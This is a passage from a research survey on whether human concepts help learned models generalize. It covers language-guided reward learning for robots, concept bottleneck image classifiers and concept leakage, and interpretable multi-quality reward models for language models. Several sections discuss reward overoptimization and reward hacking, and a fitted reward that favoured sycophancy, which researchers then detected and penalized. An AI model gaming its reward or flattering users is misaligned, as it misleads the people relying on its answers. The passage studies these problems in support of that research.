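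*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, ALGAE, in which the person no longer has to supply the features. ALGAE starts with an incomplete list of features and a few demonstrations. The robot plans the best path it can under its current reward. A language model compares this path with the person's demonstration, proposes one feature that explains the difference, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it. The robot adds the feature to its list, learns new weights from the demonstrations and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the person's.

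The tests moved either the goal or the relevant object after training. In three small grid worlds, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00, where 0 is the worst available path and 1 is the best. A reward learned directly from the raw state scored between 0.44 and 0.62. The robot arm task was harder, as the scores with a moved goal show.

| Method | Avoid laptop | Stay near table | Keep cup upright | Avoid person |
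|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Language model proposes features, no contrast | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Reward from raw state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The raw-state reward did about as well as picking a path at random, while every method that used features from the language model did better. This supports the idea that human concepts are a useful starting point when there are few demonstrations. But the methods in the second and third rows also used human concepts, and ALGAE beat them in most cases. Peng and colleagues found that these methods tended to add many irrelevant features, whereas the contrast with a demonstration helped ALGAE choose a short list that fitted what the person did. The contrast gave no advantage for avoiding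 the person, where asking the language model for a complete reward worked as well.

The simulations also used the true features to compare the two paths and decide when to stop adding features. A real robot would not have the true features, since ALGAE is supposed to discover them. If a person wants something unusual, the language model may propose a sensible feature that is not the one the person cares about.

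### Telling the reward model what to ignore

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, kept the raw state and used language to mark the parts that should not matter. In their main task, a robot arm hands over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the reward:

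mask loss = sum over irrelevant j of |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|

Like the mushroom swaps, this teaches the learner that some changes should make no difference. But here a language model uses a description of the scene to list the irrelevant numbers, so the person doesn't have to name every coordinate that matters.

The comparison method received the same instructions and demonstrations but did not use the mask loss. In simulation, it needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well on new paths with new object positions. In a test on a real robot with preferences not used in training, Hwang and colleagues chose the path with the highest learned reward from a fixed set. The gap in true reward between the chosen path and the best available one was 45 per cent smaller with the mask loss than with the comparison method, and 59 per cent smaller when the masks were perfectly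 correct. Since both methods had the instructions, the improvement came from using them to identify what to ignore.

Vague instructions made the masks worse. When the instruction was clear and about one feature, the language model kept every relevant number, and about 21 per cent of the numbers it kept were irrelevant. With instructions such as "Stay away", which leave out what to avoid, 47 per cent of the kept numbers were irrelevant and the model missed about 9 per cent of the relevant ones. Hwang and colleagues then had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and work out what the person meant. This cut the irrelevant share to about 30 per cent, but the model missed slightly more of the relevant numbers, 12 per cent.

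Such errors matter more when the learner applies the mask strictly. Hwang and colleagues also tested a version that set every irrelevant number to zero before the reward model received it. This version beat the comparison method when the masks were correct but did poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because demonstrations can't restore a number that the mask has deleted. The noise penalty only discourages the reward model from using a number, so demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask.

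## Image classifiers that must work through human concepts

Setting an input to zero prevents a model from using it. A concept bottleneck model goes further, because the part that computes the answer receives none of the input directly. Much of the evidence about these models comes from image classification, where researchers can swap the background of a picture and see whether the answer changes.

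Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the design in detail. One function, g, predicts the concepts from the image x, and a second function, f, computes the label from those predictions alone:

label = f(g(x))

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. People have to mark the concepts on the training images, but the model predicts them on new ones.

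Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns the label from the concepts as people marked them. The two functions only work together at test time.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. If λ is small, g can distort the concepts in whatever way helps to predict the label.

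### Birds and knee X-rays

The X-ray dataset had 36,369 images, with ten concepts that radiologists had graded. The bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Because the bird labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote within that species.

| Model | X-ray error (severity scale 0–3) | Bird error | Bird error with changed backgrounds |
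|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary model | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Ordinary model that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% | – |

On familiar data, the bottleneck helped slightly with X-rays and hurt with birds. The model in the last row is a control that learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not have to base its answer on them. It had the lowest error on birds and came close to the best bottlenecks on X-rays, so concept labels can help as extra training information even without a bottleneck.

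The sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the X-ray data to match the ordinary model, but it had no such advantage on the bird data. One likely reason is that radiologists grade arthritis using these same concepts, so the concept list contained nearly everything the label depended on.

A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept and f will recompute the answer. In simulated corrections, replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made it slightly worse, because f had learned to use concept values that no longer matched the concepts' names.

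### When the backgrounds change

For the last column of the table, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background. All black-billed cuckoos, for example, might appear on forest paths. At test time they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops. The ordinary model misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent.

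Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. In the training images, a forest path perfectly predicts the cuckoo. But if 40 of the 200 species had black wings, those wings would appear against 40 kinds of background, and no single background would be a good clue to them. To predict black wings from the background, g would have to memorize which 40 backgrounds go with them, and learning what a black wing looks like is probably easier.

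The shortcut is harder to learn, but it still exists. Each species was shown in one kind of place and had one set of attributes, so in training the background determined every concept. The concept predictions were wrong about 7 per cent of the time in this test, roughly twice as often as on the original photographs.

This explanation requires overlapping groups of species that share something visible. Human concepts such as "black wings" define such groups, but a feature without a name could too. The comparison left out the ordinary model that learned the concepts as a side task, so it can't show whether the gain came from the bottleneck or from the extra labels. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They stress that robustness depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

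*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes an example of a bad set of concepts. Beds mostly appeared with cats in the training photographs and with dogs in the test photographs. When the experimenters deleted the concept "cat" from a trained linear concept model, the model's accuracy on beds fell to zero, which suggests that it had relied on cats to recognize beds. The bottleneck did not prevent this shortcut because "cat" was one of the concepts the model could use. The shortcut was easy to delete because it had a name, but deleting it did not teach the model what a bed looks like.

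### Extra information in the concept scores

A classifier can still use the background of an image when its list of concepts leaves the background out, because its concept predictions can carry information other than the concepts they are named after. This is called concept leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on human concept labels.

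Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a number, not a yes or no. Scores of 0.91 and 0.94 for "black wings" both mean yes, but g could give the lower score to birds on land and the higher one to birds on water, and f could learn to use the difference. The 112 scores can carry many such signals. Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the leakage.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, measured how much information about the background remains in the concept scores. Their main dataset has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, and most training images show the bird against the matching background. They used the 112 bird attributes, none of which describes the background, and trained a separate classifier to predict the background from the concept scores.

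They compared a concept model that had learned yes-or-no concepts from human labels with one that took its scores from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so the similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and the words "black wings" can serve as a concept score without anyone labelling the photograph. The classifier predicted the background correctly 72.8 per cent of the time from the CLIP scores and 53.0 per cent of the time from the human-labelled concepts, where chance is 50 per cent.

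Kim and colleagues then measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary model scored 72.6 per cent. The model with human-labelled concepts scored 85.0 per cent, while the CLIP-based model scored only 31.6 per cent with the same 112 attribute names, so the names can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP may associate the features of waterbirds with water because web photographs show them together, and that its graded scores allow leakage. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

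In one of their tests, the attribute labels came from LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images, rather than from people. On average, only about 21 per cent of LLaVA's "yes" answers agreed with the human labels. A concept model trained on LLaVA's labels still scored 80.8 per cent on the hardest combination. Its average accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for the model trained on human labels. This complicates the case for human concepts, because it shows that concept labels can make a model rely less on the background even when the labels are often wrong.

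The other result comes from a method that used no concepts and was given only the combination of bird and background in each training image. It scored 91.4 per cent on the hardest combination and 93.5 per cent on average. If people already know which feature is spurious, labelling that one feature may work better than labelling 112 good ones.

Researchers have proposed many remedies for leakage, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) offer guidelines for designing models that leak less. Some of the remedies that Sinha and Zhang list add unnamed concepts or a direct path from the image to the label, so that the named concepts don't have to carry the extra information. This may reduce leakage into the named concepts, but it also gives spurious features another way to affect the predicted label.

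### When the model learns the wrong concept

Even without leakage, g can learn to predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of bird photographs. Hiding a bird's tail barely changed the model's prediction of the tail colour, because the model had inferred the colour from the head and body. On average, hiding the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107.

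As in the two-feature example, the labels can't rule out this shortcut if tails and heads usually match in training. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions depend less on irrelevant features. Like the use of ties for reward models, this remedy depends on which examples are chosen for training.

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested both halves of the model on data that shifted between training and test. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were the digit and its colour. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. In most of the models, f could use both concepts, but they also built one that computes each concept only from its likely causes. They used a language model to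 check which links made causal sense, and this check removed the link between colour and being odd or even.

Every model, including the causal one, failed on the reversed colours. Removing the link had corrected f, but g still predicted the digit wrongly when the colours changed. Replacing the predicted digit with the true one raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90 per cent. The other models improved less because they still used colour.

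This shows that human knowledge can fix the step from concepts to label. But once a person has supplied the correct digit, deciding whether it is odd is trivial. The correction is new information from a person, so the recovery doesn't count as generalization by the model. A reward model could not rely on such corrections, because it has to score huge numbers of outputs that nobody checks.

### Random words in place of descriptions

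If human concepts help because of what they mean, replacing them with nonsense should remove the benefit. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CLIP, which normally classifies a picture by finding the class name that matches it best. Earlier researchers had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions from the language model GPT-3, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the matches. Roth and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud".

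Across eight datasets, CLIP's average accuracy was 57.34 per cent with class names alone, 58.56 per cent with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 per cent with random text. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from averaging over many versions of the prompt. Meaning still had some effect, since accuracy fell to 55.03 per cent when Roth and colleagues gave classes each other's descriptions. Adding a broad category such as "food", which helps with ambiguous names like "boxer", raised plain CLIP's accuracy to 58.96 per cent.

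They also tested pictures that differ from ordinary photographs.

| Text added to the class name | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Photographs chosen to be difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.97 | 40.73 | 29.63 |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 65.12 | 41.09 | 29.19 |
| Random words and characters | 67.31 | 42.00 | 31.52 |

The descriptions gave no consistent benefit on these pictures, and random text did better on all three sets. However, every prompt still included the class name, which is itself a human concept. CLIP also received no further training, so it couldn't pick up a new spurious correlation. The experiment is evidence that detailed descriptions don't make CLIP more robust, but it doesn't test whether concepts can keep a model from learning a shortcut during training.

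Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran a closer test of a bottleneck by training a linear classifier that received only the similarity between a picture and each phrase on a list. On bird recognition, 512 random phrases worked as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. Accuracy was not much lower with 256 random phrases, but it dropped sharply with 64.

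Yan and colleagues think the length of the list explains this. Their version of CLIP represents each picture as an embedding of 512 numbers, and random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions. Similarities to 512 such phrases therefore preserve all the information in the embedding. A linear classifier can then express any rule it could have expressed with the embedding itself, including one that uses the background.

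Yan and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but the argument also applies to shifted data, because a list of 512 or more concepts rules out few or no shortcuts, even if every concept is meaningful. The argument does not apply to short lists. Yan and colleagues searched for the most useful phrases and reached 60 per cent accuracy on 200 bird species with 32 of them, which random words could not match. The random-word controls therefore do not show whether a short, well-chosen list makes a classifier more robust.

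### When a list of concepts should help

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, worked out how the length and completeness of the list affect learning. They assume that the true rule is linear in a d-dimensional embedding, that the data spread evenly in all directions and that the labels have no noise. For k concepts and n training examples, with n below d, the expected error is

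error with concepts = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × error without concepts + n × [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] × ε

Here ε measures how much of the true rule the concepts cannot express. If the list of concepts is complete, ε is zero and the concepts always help, with shorter lists helping more. If the list is incomplete, the second term adds an error that grows with the amount of data.

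With a 512-dimensional embedding, a list of 32 concepts and a true rule scaled so that ε runs from 0 to 1, a complete list cuts the error by 18 per cent when there are 100 examples. An incomplete list still helps at that sample size if ε is below about 0.42. The list has to be more complete to help when there is more data, and with 400 examples ε must be below about 0.17.

The formula also explains the results with random words. With 512 independent phrases, k equals d and ε is zero, so the list neither helps nor hurts. A list of 32 random directions would capture only about 6 per cent of a typical rule, leaving ε near 0.94, so the list would hurt. Any 32 directions that contained the true rule would work equally well, whether or not people understood them, so the case for human concepts depends on people being good at finding such directions.

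Koh and colleagues identified another possible source of gain, which is that concept labels may be less noisy than the final label. They analysed a linear case with a complete list and unlimited data, and bounded the error of an independent bottleneck relative to that of an ordinary model:

error ratio ≤ [(k/d) × label noise + concept noise] / [label noise + concept noise]

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept noise a tenth of the label noise, the bottleneck's excess error is at most about 10 per cent of the ordinary model's. If the two kinds of noise are equal, the bound rises to about 50 per cent.

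Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar proved that the bias from spurious features depends on how much the concept directions overlap with the spurious ones, and disappears only if they don't overlap at all. They expect human concepts to have little overlap, because people form them from varied experience. In their experiments, well-chosen concepts outperformed the full embedding when data were scarce and when the test data had shifted. But the overlap depends on the direction the model assigns to a concept, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP doesn't fully separate a duck's bill from the water around it, though people easily can.

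### Concepts under noise and blur

The most recent robustness test showed no advantage for concept models. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compared three concept models built on CLIP with a plain linear classifier trained on the same embeddings, using test images damaged in ten ways, including noise, fog and missing pixels. Two of the concept models used named concepts, and the third, DCBM, used groups of similar image fragments.

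| Model | General images, clean | General images, damaged | Birds, clean | Birds, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier | 79.7 | 56.7 | 81.4 | 59.1 |
| Label-free concept model | 75.5 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 39.7 |
| Post-hoc concept model | 72.0 | 49.7 | 77.7 | 50.8 |
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 35.1 |

The plain classifier was more accurate than the concept models throughout. On general images, damage lowered the accuracy of all four models by about the same amount, between 22 and 25 points. On birds, it lowered the plain classifier's accuracy by 22 points and the concept models' by 27 to 41. With the heaviest damage, the embeddings still resembled those of the clean images, but the highest-scoring concept changed in more than 80 per cent of images.

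These results don't contradict the theory, which predicts an advantage when the concept list is short and data is scarce. The models for general images had between 2,048 and 4,589 concepts for a 512-dimensional embedding, and even the bird models trained on about 6,000 photographs. Noise and blur also make the concepts themselves harder to see, which a broken correlation does not, so the test provides little evidence about whether concepts protect against a misleading background.

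Removing some concepts made the models more robust. Zhang and colleagues dropped the concepts whose scores changed most when training images were damaged, regardless of what those concepts meant, and then retrained the final classifier. Accuracy on damaged test images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points for general images and by 1.8 to 9.5 points for birds, whereas keeping a random subset of the same size never helped.

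## Reward models built from named qualities of a response

A concept bottleneck for text needs something to judge each concept, as radiologists did for the knee X-rays. Language models made this easy, because a developer can ask one to rate a response for factuality or detail. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues used such ratings as inputs to a reward model in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023).

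They chose 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, relevance and repetition. For each quality, a language model rated the response from 1 to 10, and the response's length served as a fourteenth input. After putting all the scores on a common scale, Go and colleagues fitted one weight per quality to preference pairs:

P(A over B) = σ(λ1 (q1(A) − q1(B)) + … + λ14 (q14(A) − q14(B)))

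Here qi is the score on quality i and λi is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the reward. Training adjusts only the 14 weights, not the language model, so the preference labels cannot add extra information to the scores. Such added information is how concept leakage arises in image classifiers.

In one of their examples, a user asks what they can create with Java. One response explains that Java is a language for creating computer applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 scored the first response higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail, 2.26 on factuality and 2.36 on attention to context. With the fitted weights of 0.246, 0.235, 0.187 and 0.043, these differences add up to a lead of 0.93, or a 72 per cent chance that a person prefers the first response. Factuality contributes 0.42 of that lead, the largest share. (The full model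 would add the other qualities.)

### What happens under optimization

Overoptimization means pushing a reward model's score so high that true quality stops keeping up. Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above the average, but half of that lead will be error. With 256 responses, the lead grows to about 4.0 and half of it is still error, so the gap between score and quality widens from 1.25 to 2, although quality is still rising. Quality falls only if the errors favour worse responses, as in the earlier example of padding.

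Go and colleagues used the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with two public reward models as the "gold" models. They trained proxies on the gold models' labels and used each proxy to select the best of up to 256 responses. The scalar reward model started from Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter language model. Flan-T5 also scored the qualities for one of the two compositional models.

The table shows the rank correlation between the average gold and proxy scores as the number of responses grew. A value of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the proxy score did. The win rates come from a separate test of reward models trained on human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and the language model Claude 2 compared that pick with a random response from the same set.

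| Reward model | Correlation, assistant conversations | Correlation, online questions | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, online questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Qualities scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Scalar, from Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The GPT-3.5 version in the first row had an easier test, because cost limited it to 16 responses. The other two rows are a fairer comparison, and in them the compositional model held up much better under optimization. Its win rate was also clearly higher on assistant conversations, but the difference on online questions was well within the margin of error.

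Go and colleagues also trained two copies of each kind of reward model on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. One copy chose the best responses and the other scored its choices. The two compositional copies gave similar scores even when the choice was among 256 responses, and they needed only about 500 training pairs to become consistent, while the scalar copies' scores diverged. Go and colleagues attribute the compositional models' consistency to their small number of weights. But consistency doesn't show that a model is right, since two copies of a model that scored responses by length alone would agree perfectly. The compositional models' scores were also closer to those of reward models trained on larger and more varied data, which is somewhat better evidence of generalization.

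### One quality or fourteen

Go and colleagues also tested the Flan-T5 score for helpfulness on its own. Its win rate on assistant conversations was 70.7 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for all 14 inputs and 58.8 per cent for the scalar model. The 3.5-point difference between the single score and all 14 inputs is about the size of either figure's standard error. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the language model's general rating, and little from the list of qualities.

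Go and colleagues suggest that the preference data was too small to train a good scalar model, whereas the prompted model could draw on what it had already learned. It fits this explanation that one of the public reward models, a scalar model trained on much more data, had a win rate of 82.9 per cent on assistant conversations, slightly above the GPT-3.5 version. The other public model scored 61.9 per cent on online questions, below the GPT-3.5 version, though the GPT-3.5 version had only one trial.

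The weights are also easy to misread as a measure of what people value. Most of the qualities rise and fall together, so, as in the example of accuracy and length, the data only weakly determine how much weight each one gets. In the Flan-T5 version, relevance had a weight of −0.056 and readability had −0.120, which, taken literally, would mean that people prefer less relevant and less readable answers.

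### Do people have to choose the qualities?

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written list with a program-generated one. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset and had it propose properties that set each response apart from five others. The program removed near-duplicates and rare properties, then built the list one property at a time, each time adding the property that most helped another language model predict the text of the responses.

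The program received the preferred responses but not the rejected ones or people's reasons for their preferences. It searched for properties that describe the data well, whether or not they determine which response people prefer. Bravansky and colleagues then had GPT-4 score responses on the chosen properties and fitted weights as before.

| Qualities | Accuracy, assistant conversations | Accuracy, online questions | Win rate, assistant conversations | Win rate, online questions |
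|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by researchers | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

Compared with an automatic list of the same length, the researchers' list predicted preferences better on assistant conversations and equally well on online questions. With 50 properties, the automatic list nearly matched the researchers' list on assistant conversations and did better on online questions. So people don't have to choose the qualities, though choosing them by hand can keep the list shorter. Longer lists did not consistently raise win rates. On online questions, the most accurate model had the lowest win rate.

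This comparison tests who chooses the qualities, not whether they need to be human concepts. The discovered properties were still short English descriptions, proposed by a model trained largely on human writing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) has the same limit because it trains a language model to write the criteria. Its method scored 63.2 on a writing benchmark outside its training domains, compared with 59.8 for a reward model that reasons before choosing.

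Limiting what a reward can depend on may help even if nobody can say what the remaining factors mean. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that computes its score from a few active factors, which it learns without names. The model resisted overoptimization and generalized better under distribution shift.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

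A fixed weight for each quality is too rigid for a general chatbot, because safety matters more in some conversations than in others. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, let the weights vary with the prompt:

r = w(x) · c(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, c is a list of concept scores, and w gives the importance of each concept for that prompt. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

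Suppose that the concepts are correctness, safety and readability. Response A scores (2, 1, 1.5) and response B scores (1, 2, 1). For a chemistry homework question, the weights might be (2, 0.2, 0.6):

- A: 2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 5.1
- B: 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0

A leads by 2.1, so the model predicts that people would choose it 89 per cent of the time. For a question about mixing household cleaners, the weights might be (0.8, 2.4, 0.4). A then gets 4.6 and B gets 6.0, so the predicted chance of people choosing A falls to 20 per cent. A reader can see that the concept scores stayed the same and that B won the second case because of safety.

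Laguna and colleagues used ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair was better on each concept. Collecting ten extra labels for every pair from people would be expensive, so the method selects which labels to collect, 320 at a time. It might select the readability label for one pair and the safety label for another.

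The best rule was to collect the labels with the highest expected information gain. Suppose one plausible version of the model gives response A a 90 per cent chance of being more readable than response B, and another gives it 10 per cent. Their average is 50 per cent, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits. The expected gain from the label is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label would help to decide between the versions. If both versions gave 50 per cent, the expected gain would be zero, since neither answer would favour one version over the other.

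Concept accuracy rose faster with this rule than with selecting concept labels at random, but preference accuracy was about the same whichever rule was used. The reward model became easier to interpret, but Laguna and colleagues did not show that it generalized better. They compared ways of choosing which concept labels to collect, and did not test the model against a scalar reward model on shifted data.

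The set-up should also have favoured the concepts, because Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's ten judgements. The ten concepts therefore covered everything the labels depended on, as the list of features did in the robot experiments. Real preferences could depend on something outside the ten concepts, and the results do not show how well the model would perform in that case.

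The main experiment used internal representations from Llama 2. When Laguna and colleagues switched to Llama 3, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement, even in concept accuracy. They point out that Llama 3 was released after the dataset and was probably trained on it. A better language model may also already represent concepts such as correctness well enough, and their experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities. In either case, an explanation adds little if the model already has the information.

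### ArmoRM and scalar models of its size

ArmoRM is a larger version of the same idea, built for practical use. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a scalar reward model based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, kept its internal representation fixed, and trained a new layer to predict 19 ratings, such as honesty, correctness and code style. A small network then divides a total weight of 1 among the ratings based on the prompt.

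Ratings hold more information than preference labels. Responses rated 1 and 5 give the same label as responses rated 2 and 3, although the first difference is much larger. But most of the ratings also rose with verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity

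They chose each λ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. This correction is easy to make when verbosity has its own score. However, if longer answers in that dataset really were better on average, the correction would also remove some deserved credit.

On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the scalar model it started from scored 83.6. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, where the score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 65.1 to 76.8. The score on ordinary chat fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design, but ArmoRM also learned from nearly 600,000 rated examples and about a million preference pairs. They did not train a new scalar layer on the same million pairs to show how much the named ratings contributed.

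*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that ArmoRM and a scalar model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, each led the RewardBench ranking when they came out. By September 2025, the scalar model was 11th and ArmoRM was 24th in the ranking that Christian and colleagues used. Three papers from 2026 compare the two models on other tests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven benchmarks, and *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results on one of those three, RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognize the better answer when style favors the worse one.

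| Test | ArmoRM | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven benchmarks | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench 2, one of the seven | 69.0 | 79.1 |
| LitBench (creative writing), one of the seven | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Average of three benchmarks | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, in Zhu and colleagues | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| RM-Bench, in *Patterning in Practice* | 69.2 | 64.7 |

The scalar model is ahead on both averages, though not on every test. The last two rows give different RM-Bench scores for the Skywork model, so which model is better on that test depends on the row. This matters less now because a newer scalar model of the same size, from the same developer, scores 92.8 in the table where ArmoRM beats the older one.

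These comparisons don't isolate the effect of named qualities, because the models also differ in training data and Llama version. URM, which adds attribute scores to a Skywork model, allows a slightly more controlled comparison. It averaged 67.7 on the seven benchmarks, one point below the scalar Skywork model. By 2026, scalar models had overtaken ArmoRM without using named qualities, so ArmoRM's early lead is weak evidence that a reward model needs them.

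### Named qualities as extra training

A reward model can also learn named qualities without having to base its overall preference on them. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two outputs that shared an internal representation, one for the overall preference and one for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The rated responses all came from the preference data, so the ratings added labels but no new text.

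They then optimized against the reward models on prompts from a different source than the training data, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The joint model was more robust than all the alternatives under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. At test time, its overall output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings, apparently because training on the ratings had already improved the shared representation.

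When Zhang and colleagues instead trained two separate models and averaged their scores, the averaged score did worse than the scalar model alone under best-of-n selection. They attribute this to the weak ratings model, which had little training data. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the named qualities helped more as a side task than as part of the answer.

### When the preference labels are biased

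A bottleneck has a clearer advantage when people don't want the reward model to reproduce everything in the labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours. They used 89 of these in their experiments and fitted weights to a language model's rankings.

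In one experiment, the preference labels had a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely learned it, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped because they would have had the same bias. Rewards built from the scored behaviours passed much less of the bias on to the model trained with them, because it was hard to express in terms of the listed behaviours.

Even with the list, the fitted reward still favoured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Because sycophancy had its own weight, Gaebler and colleagues could find this bias and penalize it. The trained models then became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training.

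It's often unclear from a single response whether agreement is sycophantic, since the user may be right. The judge therefore compared the response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. This helps with the difficulty Fein and colleagues had in separating faulty agreement from helpful agreement. But the weights improved only after a person decided that a learned preference was wrong, so the result is stronger evidence that people can inspect and change a reward than that explanations lead a learner to the right rule.

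### A readable reward can still be wrong

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, made the whole reward readable by representing it as a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to the current situation, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16, and assigns a fixed reward to each combination of results. The method learns the tests and rewards from comparisons between paths. It first estimates the value of each path, then spreads that value evenly over the path's time steps and looks for tests that fit these per-step values.

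They tested it on four simulated tasks with about 600 comparisons each, which take a person about an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. With comparisons from 62 people, the method still worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but it failed in a maze and in a driving task.

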